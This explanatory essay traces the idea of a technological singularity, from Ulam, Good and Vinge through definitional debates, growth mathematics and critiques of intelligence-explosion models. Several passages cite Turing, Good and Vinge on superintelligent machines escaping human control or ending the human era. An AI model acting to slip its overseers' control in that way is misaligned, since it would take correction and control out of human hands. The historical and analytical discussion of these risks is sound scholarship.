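# The Technological Singularity: Singularitarian and Non-Singularitarian Views on Losing Prediction and Control

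## Where the idea of a technological singularity came from and what it means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point or period at which humans can no longer predict or control technological change, usually because minds more intelligent than ours have taken over invention. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The idea is older than his essay, and people still disagree about whether a singularity will happen and whether it would be desirable. They disagree partly because writers use "singularity" for several different claims, and a reader can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

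### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving well, often because its value grows without limit near that point. For example, the formula 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date, gives 1 a year before T, 10 a tenth of a year before, and 1,000 a thousandth of a year before. At T it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. Growth of this kind has a finite-time singularity, which means that it reaches infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth has no such singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but its value is finite on every date, and no date on the curve is special. Much popular writing about the technological singularity nevertheless starts from exponential curves.

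Mathematicians also use the term "essential singularity," which appears in the history of the idea, when studying functions of complex numbers. At a pole, a milder kind of singularity, the function goes to infinity, as 1/z does at zero. At an essential singularity, it has no single limit, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z), which grows to infinity as z approaches zero through the positive numbers and shrinks to zero as z approaches it through the negative numbers.

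The best-known singularity in physics is at the centre of a black hole. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite there and the equations stop applying. The centre is surrounded by the event horizon, a surface that no light or other signal can escape from within. An outside observer cannot see past the horizon, but nothing becomes infinite at it. According to a post on Science 2.0, transhumanist writers have borrowed both ideas and call each a singularity, some meaning that a measurable quantity such as computing speed becomes infinite and others meaning a threshold like the horizon.

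Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the word "singularity" leads readers to assume an infinity somewhere in the theory and then dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. He counts nine meanings of the term in the literature, including infinite progress in finite time, which he says few if any writers find plausible. When a growth model does run to infinity, he recommends interpreting the result as physicists interpret such results elsewhere, as a sign that the system is about to change regime and that the model will stop holding before the date when it predicts infinity.

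### From acceleration to the intelligence explosion

The idea that progress is speeding up towards a limit is more than a century old. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the work of the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal output into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended the law to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had used the word itself even earlier, in a different sense. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes an 1873 essay in which Maxwell described "singular points", where an influence too small to measure decides a large outcome. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and the spark that sets a forest alight. At such a point, Maxwell wrote, prediction becomes impossible. People who speak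 of the singularity today often treat Adams's accelerating progress and Maxwell's loss of prediction as one idea.

The most quoted early passage on the idea comes from *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend and colleague Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

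It is unclear from Ulam's memoir whether the word "singularity" came from him or von Neumann. Ulam presents the sentence containing it as a summary of what the two men talked about. He doesn't put it in quotation marks, though he does use them just before the passage for von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose its present curiosity about science. Later writers usually treat the sentence about the singularity as von Neumann's own. Transpolitica introduces it with "Here's what he said", and Vinge assumed that von Neumann himself used the word.

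A page later, Ulam writes that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". Like "singularity", this is a term from complex analysis. A mathematician who knows a function in one region can often extend it into the next, in only one possible way, but cannot extend it through a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest what a mathematician might have meant by a singularity in history, a point past which a forecaster can no longer extend the pattern of the past. Even von Neumann had mixed results with this method. By Ulam's account, most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

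The passage does not concern thinking machines, which von Neumann had considered separately. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes lectures of 1949 in which von Neumann proposed a critical level of complexity for automata, machines that build other machines. Automata below that level can produce only simpler ones, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing said that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control.

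The British statistician I. J. Good turned these hints into an argument. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He thought there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that human minds could not keep up with.

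The first step of this argument is persuasive. If people designed the machine, and it is by definition a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. This does not establish that the improvements would continue, or how quickly. For them to continue, the gains must not shrink too fast from one generation to the next, and the tasks must not grow harder faster than the designers grow more capable. Good writes "unquestionably" in this passage without giving the argument about rates of improvement that his claim needs. The term he coined is still used. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which smarter minds design still smarter minds. The result is usually called superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

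Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some people who quote the passage, including Sandberg, leave out this condition. Good had worried about control for some years. In a 1959 paper, which Muehlhauser excerpts, he wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

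He opened the abstract of the 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought the first one would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he asked of the later machines, all designed by other machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also thought the first would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

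### Vinge's thesis

Vinge brought the word and the argument together in a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he describes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the central passage, reproduced by Transpolitica, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre. His physics is slightly off for his purpose, and the mistake has followed the term ever since. He wanted an image of something nobody can see into, but the horizon is what blocks the view into a black hole. The centre is where quantities become infinite.

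The full statement came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held in March 1993. Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers may build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may wake up as a superhuman entity.
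- The connection between people and computers may become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. The others involve humans, either as parts of a larger mind or as improved versions of themselves. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI. He reasoned that building on a mind that already works should be simpler than first understanding what a mind is and then building one.

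Vinge argued by analogy that superhuman intelligence would lead to runaway change. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because a change can be tested only by trying it in the world. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations at far higher speeds would be as distant from us as we are from the lower animals. They would also have every reason to create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter timescale. Vinge took this loop from Good, but he thought Good had not faced its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

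Vinge thought the name "singularity" fitted because this is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw an early symptom among his fellow science-fiction writers, who had once set their most extravagant inventions millions of years ahead but now found that careful extrapolation ran into "an opaque wall across the future" quite soon. He therefore used the word as a metaphor for a failure of models. He did write of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but an exponential curve, as noted above, has no singularity in the mathematical sense. His argument depends instead on superhuman minds. He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

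Vinge based his dates on computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. The first three of his routes largely depend on that improvement. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge gave specific years so that his own prediction would not keep moving in the same way: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." At the end of 2026, about four years of that period remain.

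Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. He wrote that if machines could not have minds, or if single neurons computed far more than most researchers supposed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever develop a mind. In 2007 he gave a whole talk on this possibility.

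However, Vinge thought that the singularity was inevitable if it was possible at all. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else develops it first. Fisher and Severini identify this claim about human rivalry as the main thing Vinge added to the argument of his 1983 piece, which had relied on the momentum of technology.

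### The claims inside the word

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on the idea. Thirteen did so, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September 1998, an open debate followed on the email list of the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists. In *Singularity*, a message to that list, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims. The first is that superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The second is that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Both claims are milder than those in his essay, which presented superhuman intelligence as inevitable and the future beyond it as hidden behind an opaque wall, not just harder to understand.

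One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observed that different authors meant different things by the singularity, and that the same author sometimes meant different things at different times. He separated three ideas. "Verticality" is the claim that technological development will become so fast that its curve on a graph is almost vertical. "Superintelligence" is the claim that minds greater than human ones will exist. "Unpredictability" is the claim that we can know next to nothing about what lies beyond the singularity. Vinge appeared to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of his definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom granted that this is a purely verbal question, but he wanted it answered so that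 people would stop talking past one another.

The three claims are separable. An economy could speed up greatly through cheap energy or better factories, without a superhuman mind. A superhuman mind could appear in a world whose factories, laboratories and laws continued at their old pace. And something can be impossible to forecast without either, as the weather is a few weeks ahead.

Anders Sandberg had by then drawn up his own list, which overlaps with Bostrom's at only one point. In his "transcension", people augment themselves or upload their minds into computers, and so become more than human, different and unknowable. The "prediction horizon" is the date after which the world becomes too strange for a given observer to say much that is useful about it, so it may be nearer for some observers than for others. Sandberg's remaining sense, the "inflexion point", conflicts with everything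 else people associate with the word. Many kinds of growth follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The inflexion point is where the curve is steepest, when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity* records that transhumanists had no clear definition of the term, and that the Extropians, in their own list of frequently asked questions, also used it for the time when technology will develop fastest.

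The clearest of these classifications is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. His 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes three schools of thought and distinguishes a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

The Accelerating Change school, in which Yudkowsky placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change builds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that the future will become different in kind once technology improves on human brains, which have produced all progress so far. Its strong claim is that the future then becomes absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as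 smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do. The Intelligence Explosion school, which descends from Good and in which Yudkowsky counted himself, holds that intelligence can improve itself in a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until minds far beyond the human level reach physical limits.

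The core claims support one another. In a single history, technology can accelerate, produce minds better than ours, advance further through their work and become very strange. But Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law to 2099. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2007 to 2099, that makes 46 doublings, or growth by a factor of roughly seventy trillion. The forecaster supposes that machines overtake human intelligence somewhere along the way, yet the curve continues at the same rate afterward.

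The forecast for 2099 assumes that human engineers will keep doing the designing, because the two-year doubling time comes from an industry in which they do. If machines that think at the speed of transistors take over the design work, as the strong Intelligence Explosion claim holds, progress should outpace the old curve, and the figure for 2099 is far too low. If the strong Event Horizon claim is true, nobody can give a figure for 2099, because that would require guessing what minds smarter than our own will decide to build. The smooth curve is therefore a reasonable forecast only if both claims are false. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, since anyone who expects superhuman minds to improve themselves rapidly up to the limits of physics is already predicting a good deal about them.

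In 2009, Sandberg found that most meanings of "singularity" fell into three broad groups, much like Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. His list of nine meanings also includes some less familiar ones, such as a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells joined into bodies, and a crisis that arrives when a society becomes too interconnected to remain stable. He also noted that people who agree on a meaning can still disagree about the scale and speed of the change. It may spread through the whole economy or lift one small group above everyone else, and it may happen at the speed of computers or over historical ages.

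Usage has not settled since. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers analyses Good's argument and applies the word to the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, applies it to a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. At Singularity University, a teaching organisation that dates from 2008, the word means little more than the disruption of one industry after another by fast-improving products, according to Transpolitica. Transpolitica's own definition requires a radical break in history that is triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasts perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Bostrom eventually gave up on the term. In the first chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, in *Past developments and present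 capabilities*), he sets aside "the miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it and turns to the machines themselves.

### Transhumanists and Singularitarians

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. It became an organised movement in the late 1980s with the Extropians, whose leading figure was Max More. In 1998 Bostrom, the philosopher David Pearce and others founded the World Transhumanist Association. A person can want a longer life and a better memory without expecting a singularity, but outsiders often take the singularity for a transhumanist doctrine because the same people discussed both subjects on the same email lists.

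In the strict sense, a Singularitarian is someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Everyone who does not share that aim is a Non-Singularitarian, including people who doubt that a singularity will come, people who expect gradual change, and people who believe a singularity is coming and want to prevent it. Many writers use "Singularitarian" more loosely. Fisher and Severini, for instance, apply it to the whole movement of people who expect the singularity. They date the movement from the 1980s and 1990s and say that it has since gone out of fashion but has deeply influenced how technical experts think.

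Fisher and Severini distinguish two questions that public debate tends to merge: whether AI that matches or surpasses human abilities will transform society, and whether that transformation would be good. They call people who answer yes to the first question transformationalists, a group that includes both enthusiasts and those who fear for human survival. In the strong version of this view, the transformation is inevitable. In the weak version, which Fisher and Severini find in Bostrom, it is only likely, provided that technology continues to develop as it has and superintelligence proves feasible.

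Vinge's example shows that a person can believe in the singularity without fully welcoming it. He thought that no law could stop it, and in the same essay he listed the physical extinction of the human race among its possible results, adding that this might not be the most frightening one. Although he was a technological optimist, he admitted that he would sometimes have been more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

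## Whether accelerating progress leads to a breaking point

Nearly every argument for a technological singularity starts from growth that feeds on itself. This feedback makes the growth curve steeper, but only some forms of it make the curve reach infinity on a definite date. Growth that will reach infinity can look almost identical to growth that won't for a long time.

### When growth has a final date

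Let W stand for a growing quantity, such as technical knowledge, and W′ for the speed at which it grows. The simplest feedback is W′ = W, so doubling the knowledge doubles the speed at which it grows. The solution is the exponential W = W₀e^t, where W₀ is the starting amount, t is time and e is about 2.718. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units of t, so there is no singular date at which W becomes infinite.

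Now make the feedback slightly stronger, so that W′ = W^(1+ε), where ε (epsilon) is any number above zero. If we divide both sides by W^(1+ε) and integrate, we get

W^(−ε) = W₀^(−ε) − εt

The right side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

T = 1/(ε·W₀^ε)

The left side is one divided by a power of W, so it can reach zero only if W becomes infinite. Growth of this form therefore has a finite-time singularity at T, however small ε is. If W₀ is 1, T is 1/ε.

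| ε | Time until W is infinite | Level that plain exponential growth reaches by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |

The singularity occurs because the doubling times shrink. With ε = 1, W takes half a unit of time to double, then a quarter, then an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. With ε = 0.01, each doubling takes only 0.7 per cent less time than the one before, but infinitely many still fit into 100 units.

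An observer would find it very hard to tell this last curve from an exponential. After one unit of time, it has reached 2.732 and the exponential has reached 2.718. After ten units, both have grown more than 20,000-fold, and this curve is still less than twice as high as the exponential.

However, shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity. Suppose W′ = W·ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm, and W starts at 2. The first three doublings take about 0.69, 0.41 and 0.29 units of time. Later doublings keep getting shorter, but so slowly that their total time grows without limit, so W never becomes infinite. W follows a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

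Exponential growth also lacks a milder kind of breaking point, the "knee of the curve". Kurzweil uses the term in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) for the point where an exponential's slow early growth becomes explosive. But the apparent bend depends on where the graph ends. If a quantity doubles every two years and the graph is scaled so that its last value touches the top, the curve is at an eighth of the full height six years before the right-hand edge, whether the graph ends in 2020 or in 2040. People living at any date on the curve can therefore see a flat past and a steep future. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling the same height, the curve is a straight line.

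A date on the curve can still matter for reasons other than the curve's shape. If computing power grows exponentially, it will at some point exceed that of a human brain, and this may be important because of what machines can then do. But the steepness of the curve is not evidence of what they will be able to do.

### Kurzweil and Moravec on the threshold

In 1999 Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to work out how strong the feedback must be to produce a singularity, an exchange Kurzweil describes in his dialogue with More. Kurzweil let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the knowledge of how to build computers. In his first model, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Leaving out the constants, V = W and W′ = V, so both grow exponentially.

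Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially. The formula he printed for this case simplifies to an exponential of t², but his equations do lead to the double exponential he describes. He thought history fitted a double exponential, since by his count computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by 2002. Even growth this fast does not become infinite at any finite date.

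Moravec replied that V = W was too pessimistic because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. If one innovation halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the computation a given number of logic gates can do, the combined gain is fourfold. This reasoning gives V = exp(W), which makes both quantities infinite at a definite time. The two men agreed that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. They then looked for the weakest assumption that would still give a singularity. Moravec found that V = exp(√W) was more than enough. The singularity seemed to appear somewhere between V = W and V = W², where he had expected none.

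Kurzweil took V = W² seriously because total computing power grows as the square of knowledge if knowledge improves each computer and also raises the resources for computing in the same proportion. He solved this case with an extra 1 in the equation, W′ = W² + 1, and got W = tan(t), which is 0 at t = 0 and goes to infinity at t = π/2, about 1.57. The extra 1 lets growth start from zero but does not cause the singularity, since W′ = W² starting from W = 1 also becomes infinite, at t = 1.

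Moravec thought that the region between W and W² was hard to analyse, and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too rapid to compute. The calculation above shows that every power of W greater than 1 gives a singularity, so among powers of W the threshold is at V = W. Other functions locate it more precisely. The time W takes to reach infinity is the integral of dW/V from W₀ upwards, so a singularity exists only if that integral is finite. It is infinite for V = W·ln W and finite for V = W·(ln W)². In the first case W grows as a double exponential, so growth just below the threshold can be easy to compute.

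Kurzweil concluded that a "rather subtle difference" in assumptions determines whether technological growth becomes infinite at a finite date or stays finite but very fast, and he assumed that the formulas would stop applying just before they reached infinity. The difference is as subtle as he said, which makes the infinity a poor guide to the future. If the rate of progress is proportional to the level of technology raised to some exponent, growth reaches infinity at a finite date when the exponent is 1.01 but never does when it is 1, and nobody can measure technological progress well enough to tell which is right. A forecaster learns more by asking how many doublings will happen before something stops them.

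### The population formula of 1960

World population can be used to test a growth law that predicts infinity at a specific date. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that dated "doomsday" to Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

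Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster suggested that people might be different because they communicate, and can therefore cooperate against nature instead of competing with one another. A larger population would then grow faster per head. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the model as N′ = a·N^(1+k), where N is the population, a is a constant and the best-fitting k is close to 1. This is the growth law with a singularity described above, with ε close to 1. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted it to 24 estimates of past population, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the constants they found:

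N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The decimal 0.87 puts the singularity in mid-November. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper's margin of error was 5.5 years either way.

For 1960, the term in brackets is 66.87. Raised to the power 0.99, it becomes 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.8 billion. The table compares the formula's results with the populations in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*.

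| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the formula erred by predicting too few people. By 2020 its value was more than three times the real population.

Accounts differ on when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993, whereas *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the evident divergence to the late 1970s. The growth rates help to explain the difference. Under the formula, population should have grown by 17 per cent in the 1960s, 21 per cent in the 1970s and 27 per cent in the 1980s. The Infoplease figures show growth of 22, 20 and 18.5 per cent. The rate was falling when it should have been rising,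 but the total was already above the curve and stayed there until the 1990s. Anyone who watched only the total would have kept trusting the formula for years after the underlying process had changed.

When ε is 1, one divided by the population should fall in a straight line to zero under the equation for W^(−ε). *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots this quantity from 10,000 BCE to 2023. The points follow a nearly straight line toward a singularity in 2030 from about 1800 to 2000, then bend away from it. Before 1700 they follow a slower curve. Yakovenko attributes the switch around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If that is right, von Foerster's single law covered two periods with different causes. Yakovenko now expects population to peak in 2030 at about 8.2 billion, while the United Nations projection that Infoplease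 reports peaks at around 11 billion.

The formula failed because, as Cohen put it, von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does leave out that possibility, but the criticism may be unfair to von Foerster. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it partly to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts to its own growth. The 1960 paper supports this reading, because it ends by discussing how to bring the average family down to just over two children.

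One contributor to Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge said that people had excitedly plotted population growth until it slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and had now moved on to computer memory and speed. He thought it natural that we pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. This is a reason to distrust any single curve, but it does not show that machine intelligence will slow down too. A critic would need to identify something that would slow it, as falling birth rates slowed population growth.

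### Whether design gets harder faster than designers get better

Hanson proposed such a cause in the same discussion. He thought that many people who accept Good's argument for an intelligence explosion imagine an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 per cent smarter. Each step lets it work faster, and they assume that the next step is no harder than the last. On that assumption, if the first step takes a year, the second takes 1/1.01 of a year, and so on, so infinitely many steps fit into 101 years. But if each step is 1 per cent harder than the one before, every step takes a year and the engineer improves by 1 per cent a year forever. If each is 2 per cent harder, progress slows down.

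Hanson argued that improvements do get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, so further schooling eventually adds less and less to a student's productivity. Computers had made chip engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks had also become harder. He added that a single gain in thinking speed lowers the cost of some kinds of production and so raises output once, but does not by itself make output grow faster afterwards.

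His examples show that difficulty rises, but they all concern people whose brains stay much the same while their education or tools improve. We cannot tell from them how difficulty would compare with the abilities of designers who could rewrite and copy themselves.

In the same discussion, More questioned two assumptions in Vinge's scenario. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. More did not doubt that human-level AI would come, but he thought speeding it up would produce only a faster human-level mind. Its imagination would still be limited, and it would still have to wait for the results of experiments. He also pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it much, so he saw no reason why machines at that level should do better.

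This last comparison overlooks that programmers can copy software a million times, or edit it and test the result the same day, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. More accepted that millions of very fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements. But he expected superintelligence to take years, decades or even centuries to improve greatly, which would be rapid by historical standards without being a sudden break.

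In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumption that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were vastly more intelligent than people. At one doubling every two years, a thousandfold gain in intelligence would take two decades, and advocates usually assume faster growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make them credible.

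Thorstad then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Like Hanson, he argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A better angler catches more, but the fish that remain are still harder to catch.

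A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If engineers can speed up only the part of an algorithm that takes nine-tenths of its running time, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster, however fast that part becomes. Hardware also has physical limits, since transistors are approaching the size of atoms and chips overheat if they draw too much power.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

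This objection depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as that opponent. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio against any fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the claim that it grows linearly means little without a specified measure. As Thorstad points out, the same applies to predictions of exponential growth.

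Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. Chalmers relies on the thesis that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that Turing's design abilities were not vastly greater than the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of a field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, cannot show that the relation holds over many later rounds of design.

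In Bostrom's argument, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied (optimization power) divided by the effort each further unit of intelligence requires (recalcitrance). If the machine supplies design effort in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential when recalcitrance is constant, but only linear when recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. According to Thorstad, Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are often plausible, such as the quick improvements that would follow the first computer emulation of a human brain, but they support a burst of progress rather than a long explosion.

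### Models of three feedback loops

The critics show that research gets harder, but they do not measure whether it gets harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. The research organisation Forethought tries to measure this. Its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could help improve AI. AI could write better software, including the methods for training new models. It could also design better chips and, with the help of robots, build the factories that make them.

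Forethought's central question is how many times research output doubles when research input doubles, a number called r. For software, the input is research effort and the output is efficiency, or how much AI a given amount of computing can support. When AI does all the research, more efficient software amounts to a larger research staff, so the output becomes the next round's input. If r is greater than 1, doubling the staff more than doubles the output, and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. r already accounts for rising difficulty, since harder problems mean less output for the same input.

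A simple model connects this condition to the growth law at the start of the section. If doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress on problems of a given difficulty, the exponent gives ε = 1 − 1/r, which is positive exactly when r is above 1.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that r for software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought uses their estimate. If the first doubling took twelve months, then at r = 1.2 the second would take 10.7 months and the third 9.5, and the formula would reach infinity after about nine years. At r = 0.4, the second doubling would take almost three years and the third eight. The range therefore includes both an explosion and a rapid slowdown. Forethought puts the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent.

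The estimate for chips is higher. Thorstad takes the eighteenfold rise in research effort behind Moore's law as evidence that growth will slow. But that rise is just over four doublings of input, while 43 years of Moore's law contain about 21 doublings of output. That is about five doublings of output per doubling of input, which agrees with Forethought's historical figure for computing hardware. Ideas became much harder to find, but the returns were still well above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Forethought expects the number to be lower if one counts only intellectual work, and to fall as chips approach physical limits, but thinks it will probably stay above 1.

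Each loop has its own delays and limits. Forethought measures the limits in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software.

| AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | about 50% | about 10^12-fold |
| Software and chip design | Many months to make new chips | about 75% | about 10^18-fold |
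| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build factories | about 90% | about 10^23-fold, using energy on Earth |

The software feedback loop has the shortest delay but is the least likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought considers it plausible that a software explosion would run out after a thousandfold gain, and that slower explosions would follow as AI took over work on chips and factories. It also considers a more gradual version plausible, in which nothing accelerates until machines do the physical work as well.

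These models address part of the critics' case by including diminishing returns and physical limits, and their results suggest that the limits are real but far away. They weaken the bottleneck argument less, because the odds apply only once AI has fully automated the relevant work. If people still do a tenth of that work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster. The odds also leave out regulation and conflict, and the estimates of r come from a period when humans did the research.

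Forethought estimates that even the limiting rise, a factor of 10^12 or 10^13, equals about four jumps in ability the size of the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. This is close to Thorstad's point that abilities lag far behind resources. Four such jumps might still produce superintelligence if they began from machines that could already do all AI research.

### How quickly the rest of the world could change

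The second assumption More questioned in 1998 was that superhuman intelligence would change everything within hours, days or weeks of its arrival. Even after an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, he argued, a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to have this effect, and would have to work largely at their pace. He expected a "Surge", his name for a fast but continuous passage to a posthuman condition. Its speed would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they surpassed everyone else.

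In his dialogue with Kurzweil, More argued that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work around the computers. He had advised companies on change and seen many projects to install customer-management software fail. The software worked, but the companies planned badly and did not change their procedures or their employees' incentives. Electricity and the telephone also took decades to spread. More argued that different parts of technology and society advance at different speeds, and the slower ones hold back the faster.

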